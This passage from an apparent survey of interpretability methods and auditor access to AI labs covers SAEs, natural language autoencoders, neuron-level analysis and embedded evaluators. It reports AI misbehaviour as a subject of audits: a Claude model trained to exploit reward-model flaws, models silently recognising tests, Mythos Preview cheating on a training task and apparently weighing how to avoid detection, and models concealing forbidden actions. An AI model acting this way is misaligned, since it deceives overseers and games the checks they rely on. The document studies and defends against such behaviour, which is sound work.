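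The choice of models and settings limits some comparisons. In the two mixtures of experts, the wider SAEs also use more latents per token, so researchers can't tell whether a difference between the wider and narrower SAEs comes from the width or the number of latents used. No model has SAEs for both its base and instruct versions. The suite also has no transcoders, so researchers can't use it to build the attribution graphs described earlier.

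Deng and colleagues trained the SAEs on Qwen's private pretraining text. They left out activations of extreme length and used OpenAI's extra loss term for dead latents, and almost no latents were dead by the end of training. Most of their paper is about using the SAEs to develop models, which the teams behind Gemma Scope and Llama Scope had left to others.

#### Steering, benchmarks and toxic text

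The steering results consist of two examples. In one, a Qwen3 model mixed Chinese into its answer to an English prompt. The researchers ranked the latents by how active they were on the answer, found one for Chinese near the top, and suppressed it, and the answer then stayed in English. In the other, they raised a latent for classical Chinese, and the model continued a modern story in a classical style. They compared neither result with prompting or difference in means, both of which had done better than SAEs in AxBench.

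For the benchmark analysis, the researchers recorded which latents were active on the last token of each question. If a few questions activate most of the latents that the whole benchmark activates, the other questions probably add little. They scored the redundancy of a benchmark with N questions as

(c₁ + c₂ + … + c_N) / F

where c_n is the average share of the benchmark's latents that n random questions activate, and F is the number of different latents that all the questions activate together. To check the score, they tested 26 model checkpoints on 17 benchmarks and measured how well small random samples of questions reproduced the full ranking of the checkpoints. The two measures of redundancy had a rank correlation of about 0.85. Both tend to rise with the number of questions, which may account for some of this, although the ranking doesn't simply follow size. GSM8K, a set of school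 mathematics problems, came out as more redundant than a benchmark with more than twice as many questions.

The researchers also found that 63% of the latents active on GSM8K were active on MATH, a set of competition problems, while 10% of those active on MATH were active on GSM8K. They suggest that a developer who uses MATH can safely drop GSM8K, which is a strong conclusion given that 37% of GSM8K's latents were not active on MATH. Across 28 pairs of benchmarks, the overlap in latents correlated with the similarity of the models' scores at 0.68, or 0.76 after the researchers controlled for general ability.

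To detect toxic text, they counted how often each latent was active on 2,000 toxic and 2,000 clean examples. They kept the one to ten latents with the largest difference and labelled a new text toxic if any of these was active on any token. In English, this rule reached an F1 score above 0.90, where 1 means it finds every toxic text and raises no false alarms. The latents chosen with English examples also worked well in Russian and French, but much less well in Arabic, Chinese and especially Amharic. Using a tenth of the examples kept about 99% of the performance.

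Deng and colleagues did not compare their rule with an ordinary probe trained on the same examples. Earlier studies of Gemma had found that such probes usually do at least as well as SAE latents, so the score shows that the rule works but not that the task requires an SAE.

#### Changing how a model trains

The fine-tuning and reinforcement-learning experiments are more informative because they have baselines. In one, the researchers looked for safety-related latents in Qwen3 8B that their existing safety examples never activated. GPT-4 wrote new prompts from the descriptions of these latents, and the researchers kept only those that activated the intended latent. The table shows the results, in percent, of fine-tuning on different sets of examples.

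| Safety examples | Harmful requests that succeeded | Harmless requests refused | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 real | 22.0 | 34.5 | 71.75 |
| 4,000 real, 4,000 synthetic without target latents | 20.0 | 36.0 | 72.00 |
| 4,000 real, 4,000 synthetic with target latents | 24.0 | 20.5 | 77.75 |
| 120,000 real | 21.0 | 21.5 | 78.75 |

With the targeted examples, the model came close to the accuracy it reached with 15 times as many real ones. Accuracy here is 100 minus the average of the two error rates. But all of the gain came from answering more harmless requests, and the model also complied with slightly more harmful ones.

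Another experiment tried to stop Qwen from answering in the wrong language. A Chinese latent rises in value over the tokens before Qwen switches to Chinese, so the researchers added a penalty during fine-tuning whenever the latent exceeded its usual value for text in other languages. In the 1.7-billion-parameter model, unwanted Chinese appeared in 0.81% of answers after ordinary fine-tuning, 0.53% with the better of two simpler methods, and 0.22% with the SAE penalty. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the figures were 0.96%, 0.70% and 0.66%, so the SAE penalty had almost no advantage. It was much better at preventing unwanted Korean, which appeared in 0.07% of answers, compared with 0.22% for the best alternative. In a separate comparison on the larger model, the penalty lowered the MMLU score from 52.2 to 50.1 and raised a programming score from 95.9 to 98.3.

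The last experiment tried to reduce answers that repeat the same text endlessly. Models do this too rarely for ordinary reinforcement learning to correct it. The researchers therefore used a repetition latent to steer one answer in each group of answers to a prompt, so that the model received a low reward for repeating itself. Endless repetition fell to a very low level in models with 1.7, 8 and 30 billion parameters, while ordinary reinforcement learning reduced it only modestly. Effects on other abilities were mixed. The 30-billion-parameter model's score on multilingual mathematics rose from 76.6 to 82.4, compared with 77.6 after ordinary reinforcement learning, but the 8-billion-parameter model got slightly worse at following instructions.

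This is a sensible use of steering, because it doesn't matter if steering damages the text of an answer the model learns to avoid. The researchers had first tried and failed to steer towards good answers, since steering can't supply exact reasoning over many steps. They did not test whether a looping answer made without an SAE, for example by copying one passage many times, would have worked as well.

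Outsiders can try to repeat most of these experiments, since the models and the SAEs are public. In May, Neuronpedia added pages for one middle layer in each of three Qwen3.5 models. But Deng and colleagues prohibit using interpretability tools "for non-scientific research purposes to interfere with model capabilities" or to spread harmful content, and say that violators lose their authorization.

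### Natural language autoencoders

A researcher with an SAE still has to work out what each latent means, usually from the passages that activate it. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, skip this step by making the bottleneck of the autoencoder ordinary text. Their natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two language models, and it processes an activation h from layer ℓ of the model under study as follows:

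1. The verbaliser is a full copy of the model. Its prompt asks for a description of a vector and contains a placeholder token, whose embedding the researchers replace with a rescaled copy of h. The verbaliser then writes an explanation z, usually a few short paragraphs.
2. The reconstructor is a copy of the model's first ℓ layers. It reads z without seeing h, and a learned linear map with a constant offset turns its activation at the last token into an estimate ĥ.
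3. The training program computes the error ‖h − ĥ‖². The reconstructor learns by gradient descent to reduce this error. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning, with −‖h − ĥ‖² as the basis of its reward, to write explanations from which the reconstructor can recover h.

The verbaliser has not been trained to read a layer-ℓ activation in place of a word, and without preparation it writes nonsense. The researchers therefore first had Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and list what a language model would probably be thinking about at the end of each. They trained the verbaliser to produce these lists from activations and the reconstructor to do the reverse. After this preparation alone, the reconstructions explained about 30 to 40% of the variance in the activations, and joint training raised the figure to 60 to 80%. In some early runs without the preparation, reconstruction improved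 while the explanations turned into garbled text, because the objective does not reward readable English.

One test reused the carrot poem with Claude Opus 4.6. At the line break, the explanation mentioned a rabbit. The researchers edited the explanation, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They then ran both versions through the reconstructor and steered Opus with the difference between the two results. The steered model ended the poem with "mouse" or "house" only about half the time, and some of the poems were incoherent.

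#### The audit of Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic used NLAs in its safety audit of Opus 4.6 before release. An early version of the model sometimes answered English prompts in another language, such as Russian. The NLA explanations mentioned Russian long before the answer began, as if the model had inferred that the user was really a Russian speaker. The researchers therefore suspected faulty training examples, and they found some in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language. A researcher using a probe has to choose a concept to test for, and it's hard to see which one they would have chosen here.

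The researchers also used NLAs to look for cases in which Opus recognised a test without saying so. They had a language model check the explanations for 50 random tokens from each answer for signs that Opus had recognised a test. More than 5% of answers showed such signs on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those Opus never mentioned a test in its output. The method also flagged two of 50 ordinary coding sessions, both about designing evaluations. More realistic prompts tended to lower the share of flagged answers. Steering towards the idea of a test raised it, and steering away lowered it.

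These checks support using the method to compare evaluations, but the percentages don't measure how strongly Opus suspects a test. On one evaluation, in which the model has a chance to blackmail an engineer, NLAs found signs of awareness less often than Opus openly stated its suspicion. Even tokens next to such statements had explanations that didn't mention a test.

In another experiment, AI agents investigated a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that Anthropic had trained to exploit supposed flaws in reward models, the systems that score answers during training. Agents with an NLA could find this hidden motive without access to the training data. SAEs from the same layer, trained on the same general text, did not reliably help the agents. The comparison somewhat favours the NLA, because both of its parts started as copies of the altered model and so already contained what that model had learned.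 The text from an NLA for a later layer included individual flaws but not the general idea of exploiting reward models.

#### Explanations that identify without describing

NLAs often invent details. For a text about Korean historical records, one explanation named a specific chronicle that the text didn't mention. Claims about general themes were right more often than claims about names or quotations, and claims that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. The overall rate of false claims stayed about the same throughout training. A reader can check claims about the text against the text, but has no such check for claims about the model's reasoning, which interest researchers most.

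*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) argues that the training objective is at fault. An explanation only has to contain enough information to identify the activation, which it can do while describing the activation wrongly. Suppose the verbaliser wrote "Paris" for every activation about London and vice versa. The reconstructor could learn the swap and reproduce every activation perfectly, even though all the explanations would be false.

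Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for hidden codes by paraphrasing the explanations, shuffling their points and translating them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, so the explanations probably don't hide a message in their exact wording. But a code that swapped city names would survive all of these changes. Deleting single claims gave better evidence, because it increased the reconstruction error more when the claim was true than when it was false. This difference held on average but was too noisy to show which individual claims to trust.

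Researchers looked for better tests in two later papers. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) uses stories and marketplace scenes built from fixed templates, so the researchers know exactly what each activation can contain. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) built tests from auditing tasks, such as noticing that a misleading hint had influenced a model. They extended NLAs to read several layers and tokens at once and reduced the number of false claims. They found that scores on all their tests rose early in training but some auditing scores fell if training went on for long, so a developer can't rely on reconstruction error alone to decide when to stop.

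#### Versions for open models

Anthropic released its training code and NLAs for several open-weight models, so outsiders can use these NLAs, unlike the company's SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet. Lin and Chanin (2026) announced in *Natural Language Autoencoders* that Neuronpedia was hosting two of them, for layer 41 of Gemma 3 27B and layer 53 of Llama 3.3 70B. Goodfire had already released its SAE for layer 50 of the same Llama model, so outsiders can compare the two methods on nearly the same activations.

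NLAs need a lot of computation. The main stage of training for a single layer of Gemma 3 27B took 1.5 days on 16 H100 GPUs, or 576 GPU-hours. Explaining one activation takes about 500 tokens of output, so it is impractical to explain every token of a text longer than about ten thousand tokens. The verbaliser for Llama 3.3 70B needs another 140 GB of memory, as much as Llama itself. Researchers without such hardware can use Neuronpedia's API, which by default allows 120 requests an hour with up to 16 tokens each, or 1,920 explained tokens an hour.

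Lin and Chanin also gave the verbaliser the directions of SAE latents instead of activations. It sometimes produced labels that matched the passages on which the latents were active. They stress that the trial was unscientific. Cheaper and better labels would still help, because poor labels explained much of the SAEs' weak performance at detecting concepts in AxBench.

### The Jacobian lens

Anthropic's 2026 paper on what it calls a model's workspace uses a simpler way to connect activations with words, the Jacobian lens. It improves on the logit lens, which works badly when an earlier layer represents things differently from the last one. The Jacobian lens first estimates how the rest of the model usually transforms a change at layer ℓ:

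J_ℓ = average of ∂h_last / ∂h_ℓ

Here h_ℓ is the activation at layer ℓ, h_last is the activation at the final layer, and the average covers many tokens and texts. Multiplying J_ℓ by the unembedding matrix gives one direction per token in the vocabulary. A researcher can compare an activation with the direction for "Paris" to see whether the model is disposed to output "Paris", or add that direction to the activation to make that output more likely. If J_ℓ left every vector unchanged, the result would be the logit lens.

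The directions are a kind of dictionary, but nobody has to label its entries or train it to reconstruct activations. Computing the directions takes gradients, so it requires the model's weights. The dictionary has no separate direction for an idea that no single token expresses. Neuronpedia added the lens in July 2026 and an improved version in October, according to its blog, *The Residual Stream*.

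Anthropic showed on its own closed models that such directions in the middle layers influence the output. Elie's *J-space, open models* describes six informal experiments on open-weight models. Elie isn't a specialist in the field and let Anthropic's model Fable design much of the work, run it almost independently and write it up, so the results are best read as suggestions for more careful studies.

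Elie compared the directions for 4,096 common tokens between layers. In Qwen3 1.7B, the layers fell into an early block, a long middle block and a short final one, much as Anthropic's account of a workspace implies. The directions overlap so much that, in a typical layer, they spread over the equivalent of only 200 to 600 independent dimensions.

Another experiment tested whether the middle layers hold information for later use. If they do, a small change there should affect the output for longer than a change elsewhere. In texts of 128 tokens, the effect of a change in one middle layer barely faded between 12 and 96 tokens later, though this was partly an artefact of the short texts. In one model, the effect at 96 tokens was 56% of the effect at 12 tokens on short texts, and 26% on texts of 4,096 tokens. The effects of changes in the early layers lasted longest, which counts against the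 simplest version of the workspace idea. All these measurements also depend on the text used for the average.

### Reading the neurons themselves

The argument for SAEs began with neurons that seemed to have no single meaning. In January 2026, Arora, Wu and colleagues reported in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that a circuit made of MLP neurons can be as sparse as one made of SAE latents, and they used this to trace circuits without a dictionary. In October, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire went further in the essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, arguing that the field had misread the evidence against neurons. Cammarata had helped produce some of that evidence, including OpenAI's 2023 attempt to explain the neurons of GPT-2 XL.

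Part of the argument depends on how newer models build their neurons. In Llama and Qwen, a neuron reads the vector x along two directions, g and u, and computes the value

a = SiLU(g · x) × (u · x)

SiLU is close to zero for strongly negative inputs and leaves large positive ones almost unchanged, so g determines whether the neuron is active. The neuron then adds a times a fixed vector w to the residual stream. Since u · x can have either sign, an active neuron can add or subtract a multiple of w. Cammarata calls these two cases the neuron's poles and examines each separately. A neuron with one clear function at each pole can seem to have no clear function to someone who mixes examples from both.

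In preliminary audits of Qwen3 32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% remain unexplained. Mixture-of-experts models, including ones as large as Kimi K3, gave similar results. By contrast, the median neuron in Anthropic's one-layer model scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability in 2023.

Cammarata thinks that many apparently unrelated meanings of a neuron grow out of one another during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think "iy" and "do it yourself" were an arbitrary mixture. If neurons develop this way, their meanings are related for a reason that a researcher can hope to understand. There would be no such reason if superposition had packed unrelated features together simply because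 they rarely occur at the same time.

Cammarata acknowledges that the 90% figure is rough. It depends on how weak an activation has to be before the researcher ignores it, and on what counts as one job. A neuron for the Titanic also responds weakly to steam engines and other voyages, which one person might count as one theme and another as three.

#### Three measurements on Qwen

Goodfire followed the essay in November with a technical paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, in which Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied the mixture-of-experts model Qwen3.6 35B-A3B. To test how many neurons the model needs, they set the weakest 92.2% of neuron values to zero for each token, which raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. For each neuron, they then grouped the situations in which it mattered by the circuits it took part in. Most neurons had either a single group or one group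 that accounted for nearly all of their influence.

Finally, AI agents wrote a description of each neuron, and the researchers tested the descriptions in three ways. A language model used them to predict whether a neuron would be active on a passage, and was right 95% of the time. Replacing a neuron's strong values with values predicted from its description repaired 73% as much of the damage from removing the neuron as the best such replacement could. New texts written from the descriptions activated neurons more strongly than anything in a sample of 10 billion tokens.

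The 95% is less impressive than it sounds because the comparison was with random text. A random passage seldom mentions Colorado, so even a loose description of a Colorado neuron would score well. AxBench had used harder examples. Repairing the damage is a more demanding test because it requires predicting the neuron's value at every token.

#### What neurons contribute

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, reached similar conclusions at Anthropic by looking at what neurons add to the residual stream as well as what activates them. One neuron in layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct is active on text about a password-cracking program and on text about who wrote the Gospels. The two subjects are linked by the neuron's effect on the output, since in both cases it makes the model more likely to output "John", for John the Ripper and the Gospel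 of John. An automatic description based on the texts alone didn't mention "John".

They used the Jacobian lens to read these outputs and found that neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of sampled cases. A neuron's output also kept roughly the same meaning when they moved it to most other layers. Making the model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact.

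In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap tested neurons on practical tasks in open-weight models. Neurons detected harmful text better than keyword search but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. SAE latents give much the same result but require training a dictionary. Neurons worked about as well as trained methods for steering, and they helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models. Shone and Dunlap also used neurons to show that most of the methods tested for making a model forget dangerous knowledge seem to hide it instead of removing it.

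#### Objections

The claim that models need few neurons came from a single model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (2026), by the pseudonymous writer inneratom-ai, repeats the test on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters, allowing the same 2.9% rise in prediction error. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. Even 21.5% is almost three times the 7.8% that Goodfire found, possibly because a mixture of experts has already chosen part of its network for each token.

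The number of neurons matters more to someone who has to read them, and it rose with model size. The largest Gemma 3 model needed about 20 times as many per token as the smallest. Goodfire's own result still leaves 320 neurons per layer for each token, not counting one always-on expert that the test left alone. The SAEs in Qwen-Scope use 50 or 100 latents, which give the researcher a shorter list but leave out some of what the model represents.

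Neurons may also have several meanings in some models and few in others. Gurnee and colleagues found strong signs of superposition in the early layers of Pythia, and Cammarata attributes much of the confusion in an old image model to its architecture. Researchers at Anthropic don't all agree either. In August, Turner, Wu and Batson still described neurons as contributing to several features depending on context, in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (2026). They add that the weights between units would not be easy to read even if the units themselves were perfectly readable. Two units that never act together can have a large weight between them because all units share the same residual stream.

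testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, a reply to Goodfire, points out that nobody outside the companies knows whether the findings apply to closed models with unpublished architectures.

#### What readable neurons would mean for outsiders

Outside researchers would gain most if neurons proved good enough, because every open-weight model already contains them. A group with a copy of K3.1 Pro could study its neurons on the day of release, instead of waiting for someone to train SAEs or testing whether the SAEs for K3 still worked. It could also study every MLP layer at once, whereas training an SAE for even one layer of a model that size is a large project.

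The group would still need enough GPUs to run the model, and someone would have to describe the neurons. Shared resources remain useful here, such as the pages Neuronpedia published in November for 8.6 million neurons in nine models. A circuit made only of neurons also doesn't explain attention, so it has some of the same gaps as Anthropic's attribution graphs.

### Anthropic's priorities in December 2026

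The companies that had done most to develop dictionaries were meanwhile changing their goals. Google DeepMind's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that it had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems with more direct practical value. Anthropic was still working on SAEs in June 2026, when its *Circuits Updates* described a version that averages over a whole turn of a conversation. On 3 December, Jack Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) announced a change at Anthropic similar to DeepMind's.

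The team previously aimed mainly to explain neural networks completely, by breaking them into understandable parts and describing how the parts interact. It now concentrates on work that can improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, alongside basic research on how models think and generalise. One reason for the change is that models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way, so its written reasoning may reveal less about what it intends. Another reason is that Claude and other systems have attacked real computers and tried to conceal forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what the models were thinking when they did this.

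OpenAI has also found written reasoning harder to monitor in GPT-6 Astra than in GPT-5.6 Sol. Lindsey says concern about unwritten reasoning makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect a model's activations directly.

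## What closed laboratories publish, how late, and whom they admit

Outside researchers can learn about the internals of closed models such as Claude and GPT-4 in two ways. They can read what the developers publish, and since autumn 2026 a few of them can work inside the companies as safety assessors. Published work comes out months after the model, but outsiders often wait as long for a public dictionary of an open-weight model. Closed and open-weight models differ more in what outsiders can do after the wait than in how long they wait.

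### How long outsiders wait

The first table shows the time between the day customers could first use a closed model and the day its developer published the main paper on its internals.

| Closed model | Public release | Main paper on its internals | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 14 March 2023 | 6 June 2024 | 14.8 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 4 March 2024 | 21 May 2024 | 2.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 4 November 2024 | 27 March 2025 | 4.7 |
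| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | 7 May 2026 | 3.0 |

GPT-4 took longest partly because the method didn't exist when OpenAI released the model. Cunningham and colleagues described their SAEs for Pythia six months after that release, and OpenAI's paper came about nine months later. GPT-4o had come out three weeks before the paper, so GPT-4 was no longer OpenAI's newest model.

For open-weight models, the second table counts from the release of the weights to the first public dictionary.

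| Open-weight model | Weights released | First public dictionary | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | February 2019 | Joseph Bloom's SAEs, February 2024 | 60 |
| Pythia | April 2023 | Samuel Marks's SAEs for the 70M model, December 2023 | 8 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 27 June 2024 | Gemma Scope, 31 July 2024 | 1.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 23 July 2024 | Llama Scope, October 2024 | 3 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 20 January 2025 | Goodfire's SAEs, 27 March 2025 or later | at least 2 |
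| Gemma 3 | 12 March 2025 | Gemma Scope 2, December 2025 | 9 |
| Qwen3.5 | February 2026 | Qwen-Scope, by May 2026 | up to 3 |

Some of these dates are approximate. Goodfire dates its post on R1 only to 2025, but the post cites Anthropic's circuit-tracing paper, which came out on 27 March. Smaller sets of SAEs may have circulated before the ones listed for Pythia and Llama 3.1, so the true waits for those models could be shorter.

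GPT-2 is a special case because it came out years before anyone trained SAEs on language models. For the other open models, outsiders waited one to nine months for a dictionary. For each of the three Claude models, they waited two and a half to five months for a paper. With so few models, these ranges are not evidence that either side is faster.

Gemma 2 had the shortest wait for SAEs because Google DeepMind made both the model and the SAEs. It released the 2-billion-parameter version on the same day as Gemma Scope. Llama 3.1 and R1 are better examples of how quickly outsiders can produce SAEs, because the groups that trained them had no special access to the models. They needed about three months for Llama 3.1 and at least two for R1.

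The tables don't show that outsiders can experiment with a dictionary for Llama, whereas a paper on Claude only gives them results to read. They also don't show that outsiders can start work on an open model the day it is released, without waiting for a dictionary. The first table excludes closed models whose developers never published such a paper, because they have no delay to measure.

The tables also don't count work done before a model's release. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used natural language autoencoders (NLAs) in the audit of Opus 4.6 before its release, so Anthropic had the method at least three months before it published the paper. A researcher named Chalnev independently developed a closely related method at about the same time, according to the paper, but could not apply it to Claude.

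### What the companies withhold, and why

| Withheld | What the companies offer instead | What outsiders can't do |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | An API or a chatbot | Record or change activations, or repeat an experiment after the model is withdrawn |
| Full dictionaries and NLAs for closed models | Viewers with selected examples; NLAs for some open models | Test a label on new text, or look for concepts that the dictionary lacks |
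| Architecture and size | Very little | Tell whether a finding about open models is likely to apply |
| Training data | General descriptions | Trace a behaviour to the examples that caused it |
| Failed attempts | Occasional estimates, such as Anthropic's that its graphs gave insight on about a quarter of prompts | Work out how often a method succeeds |

Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it can't share all the information relevant to its safety work, because some of it could help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive, such as details of computing power and training.

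Some of this secrecy is better justified than the rest. Misuse is a strong reason to keep weights private, because anyone who has them can fine-tune the model until it no longer refuses harmful requests, and the developer can't recall a copy. Even weights shared only with trusted people can leak, as those of the first LLaMA did.

Misuse is a much weaker reason to withhold an SAE, which does nothing without the model's activations. An SAE would reveal something about the model's size, but that is more useful to a competitor than to a criminal. Researchers everywhere tend to leave failed attempts out of their papers, and neither misuse nor competition fully explains this. The omission matters less for open models because other people can repeat the work and discover the failures themselves.

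### Whether text is enough for an audit

Many critics of this secrecy want auditors to have access to more than a model's text output, but don't ask companies to publish their weights. In 2023, Bucknall and Trager called for APIs that reveal more about a model than commercial ones do. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues cite their work as a reason for building NNsight and NDIF, which give researchers this kind of access to open models.

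Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, describe problems with audits that use only a system's inputs and outputs. Auditors can't test every possible input or study the parts of the system separately. A chatbot's refusal, for example, might come from the model or from a filter in front of it. A developer who knows the tests can also correct the answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw.

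The paper also lists which techniques each level of access allows. Auditors who can only send queries have four: test sets, attacks written by hand, attacks developed on another model, and automated searches that don't use gradients. Those who can also see output probabilities have a fifth. With "de facto white-box" access, where auditors can run any process on the model but can't copy it, they have ten, including gradient-based attacks, fine-tuning and interpretability. Full access to the weights adds only the ability to copy them.

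This comparison weakens the security argument. The risk that an auditor will leak the weights is a reason to prevent copying, and an auditor who can't copy the weights can still use all ten techniques. Casper and colleagues suggest protecting the model with special APIs, secure rooms and legal agreements like those for audits in other industries. Even with these protections, an auditor could still pass on what they learn about the model.

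Audits also benefit from information that isn't in the weights, such as training data, source code and the developer's own test results. Casper and colleagues call this "outside-the-box" access. An auditor who has it can trace a problem to a decision the developer made, or design tests around known weaknesses.

Casper and colleagues report that in 2021, while lobbying the European Union over its AI Act, Google said there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than direct access to its source code, such as testing its inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated.

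*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) more carefully defends tests that use only inputs and outputs, on the grounds that they show how the system would behave in practice, work on any kind of model, and avoid some of the risks of deeper access. But the paper describes this level of access as the minimum for an informative audit and does not settle when auditors need more.

The answer probably depends on what the auditor wants to know. An auditor can find out whether a hiring system rejects more women than men by submitting applications and counting the rejections. It is much harder to tell from text alone whether a model behaves well only because it has recognised a test, since the auditor can't trust the model's behaviour in the test.

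### Evidence from inside the model in safety audits

When Anthropic releases a model, it publishes a system card, a report on the model's abilities and safety tests. The audits behind recent system cards have included interpretability work, and those for Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview used NLAs among other tools. When Mythos Preview cheated on a training task, the NLA explanations suggested that it was thinking about how to avoid detection.

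Anthropic's announcement of the method gives figures for how often the explanations suggested that Claude recognised a test without saying so. They did on 26% of the 500 programming problems in SWE-bench Verified. The figure was 16% in a test of whether Claude would take destructive actions while writing code, such as deleting important files, although Claude never mentioned a test. It was below 1% in real conversations with users who had agreed to let Anthropic train on their data.

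Outside researchers cannot check the 26% figure because they would need Claude's activations and the NLA that Anthropic trained to read them, and the company has released neither. Anyone who pays for the API can give Claude the same problems and search its answers for remarks about being tested, but Anthropic reports that the answers almost never contain such remarks.

The comparison with real conversations also has a weakness, because programming problems differ from most chats in many ways that might affect the explanations. The 50 ordinary coding sessions in the full paper make a fairer comparison. The method flagged 4% of them, which is still far below 26%, but the sample is small.

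Outsiders can test the method on other models. A researcher could run Gemma or Llama on the same programming problems and use the public NLAs for those models to see how often the explanations mention a test. If the explanations mentioned a test just as often after the researcher rewrote the problems to look like ordinary work, that would cast doubt on the method, though it wouldn't show what Claude represents.

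In the announcement's experiment with the altered Claude 3.5 Haiku, agents with an NLA but no access to the training data found the hidden motive in 12 to 15% of attempts, compared with less than 3% for agents with other interpretability tools. Even with an NLA, agents failed in at least 85% of attempts, so an audit that finds no hidden motive is weak evidence that there is none.

### METR at Anthropic

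On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving "employee-like access" to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. Anthropic said it wanted to narrow the gap between evaluators' understanding of its systems and its own. It is also working with two other evaluators, SecureBio and Accenture.

The six-member METR team has company equipment and a workspace, according to *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026). The team can use internal tools and systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk-assessment team, according to *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026). That comparison doesn't establish whether METR can record activations, which depends on the tools the risk-assessment team has.

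METR publishes its own conclusions, and Anthropic can't veto them, as Boero (2026) notes in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. Anthropic can still require METR to remove some sensitive information.

METR's earlier work for Anthropic had stricter terms. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the company's internal report, and Anthropic could have blocked its publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and METR limited its changes in response to the company's comments to wording, clarifications and some points of method. Readers had to take METR's word for this, but METR did disclose the terms.

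METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), a second review published on 5 November, drew on much more, including a private version of Anthropic's report and extensive unpublished data that the company shared. Anthropic could redact non-public information from the review, but METR could say whether it had done so and whether any findings depended significantly on what was removed. METR agreed with Anthropic that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Outside evaluators can therefore publish an unwelcome conclusion, though readers can't examine all the evidence for it.

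### Four organisations at OpenAI

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September 2026 that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access" to its internal systems. Later that month, OpenAI published principles for outside assessors. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, one was that the company should have time to fix problems before assessors publish them. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations: Apollo Research, METR, Goodfire and Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory. Apollo studies whether models secretly work against their developers, and it employed three of the researchers who wrote the 2024 paper with Casper.

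The table summarises both companies' arrangements, using the assessors' announcements and the terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

| Assessor and host | What it can examine | What it can publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Internal tools and systems | Its own risk assessments; Anthropic has no veto but can require redactions |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Selected released and unreleased models, training checkpoints, training data and monitoring records | Two reports; OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information |
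| Goodfire at OpenAI | Model internals, to monitor and debug training | Findings as the work proceeds; the main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |
| METR at OpenAI | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | Its own findings; OpenAI can redact confidential information and request a delay |
| Transluce at OpenAI | A few models, with their unedited reasoning, and internal safety tests | A report on released models only; OpenAI can request redactions |

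Of the four projects at OpenAI, only Goodfire's focuses on activations. Goodfire will bring in interpretability researchers and analyse the models with its own software. The other three projects mainly examine what models write and do, and OpenAI's tests and monitoring. METR, for instance, can sample text from checkpoints. Assessors work in a secure environment on OpenAI's premises, so they have at most what Casper and colleagues call de facto white-box access.

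Goodfire could in principle do for OpenAI's models what it did for R1, but other researchers couldn't check the results by downloading the SAEs and the model. Goodfire's independence is also harder to judge, because its main task is to help OpenAI improve its models. Mowshowitz compares the arrangement to contract work, but also cites a report that Goodfire turned down an acquisition offer from OpenAI worth more than $5 billion, which would suggest that it values its independence.

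#### What assessors can say

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months at OpenAI looking for signs that models try to subvert attempts to align or control them. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may tell readers and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

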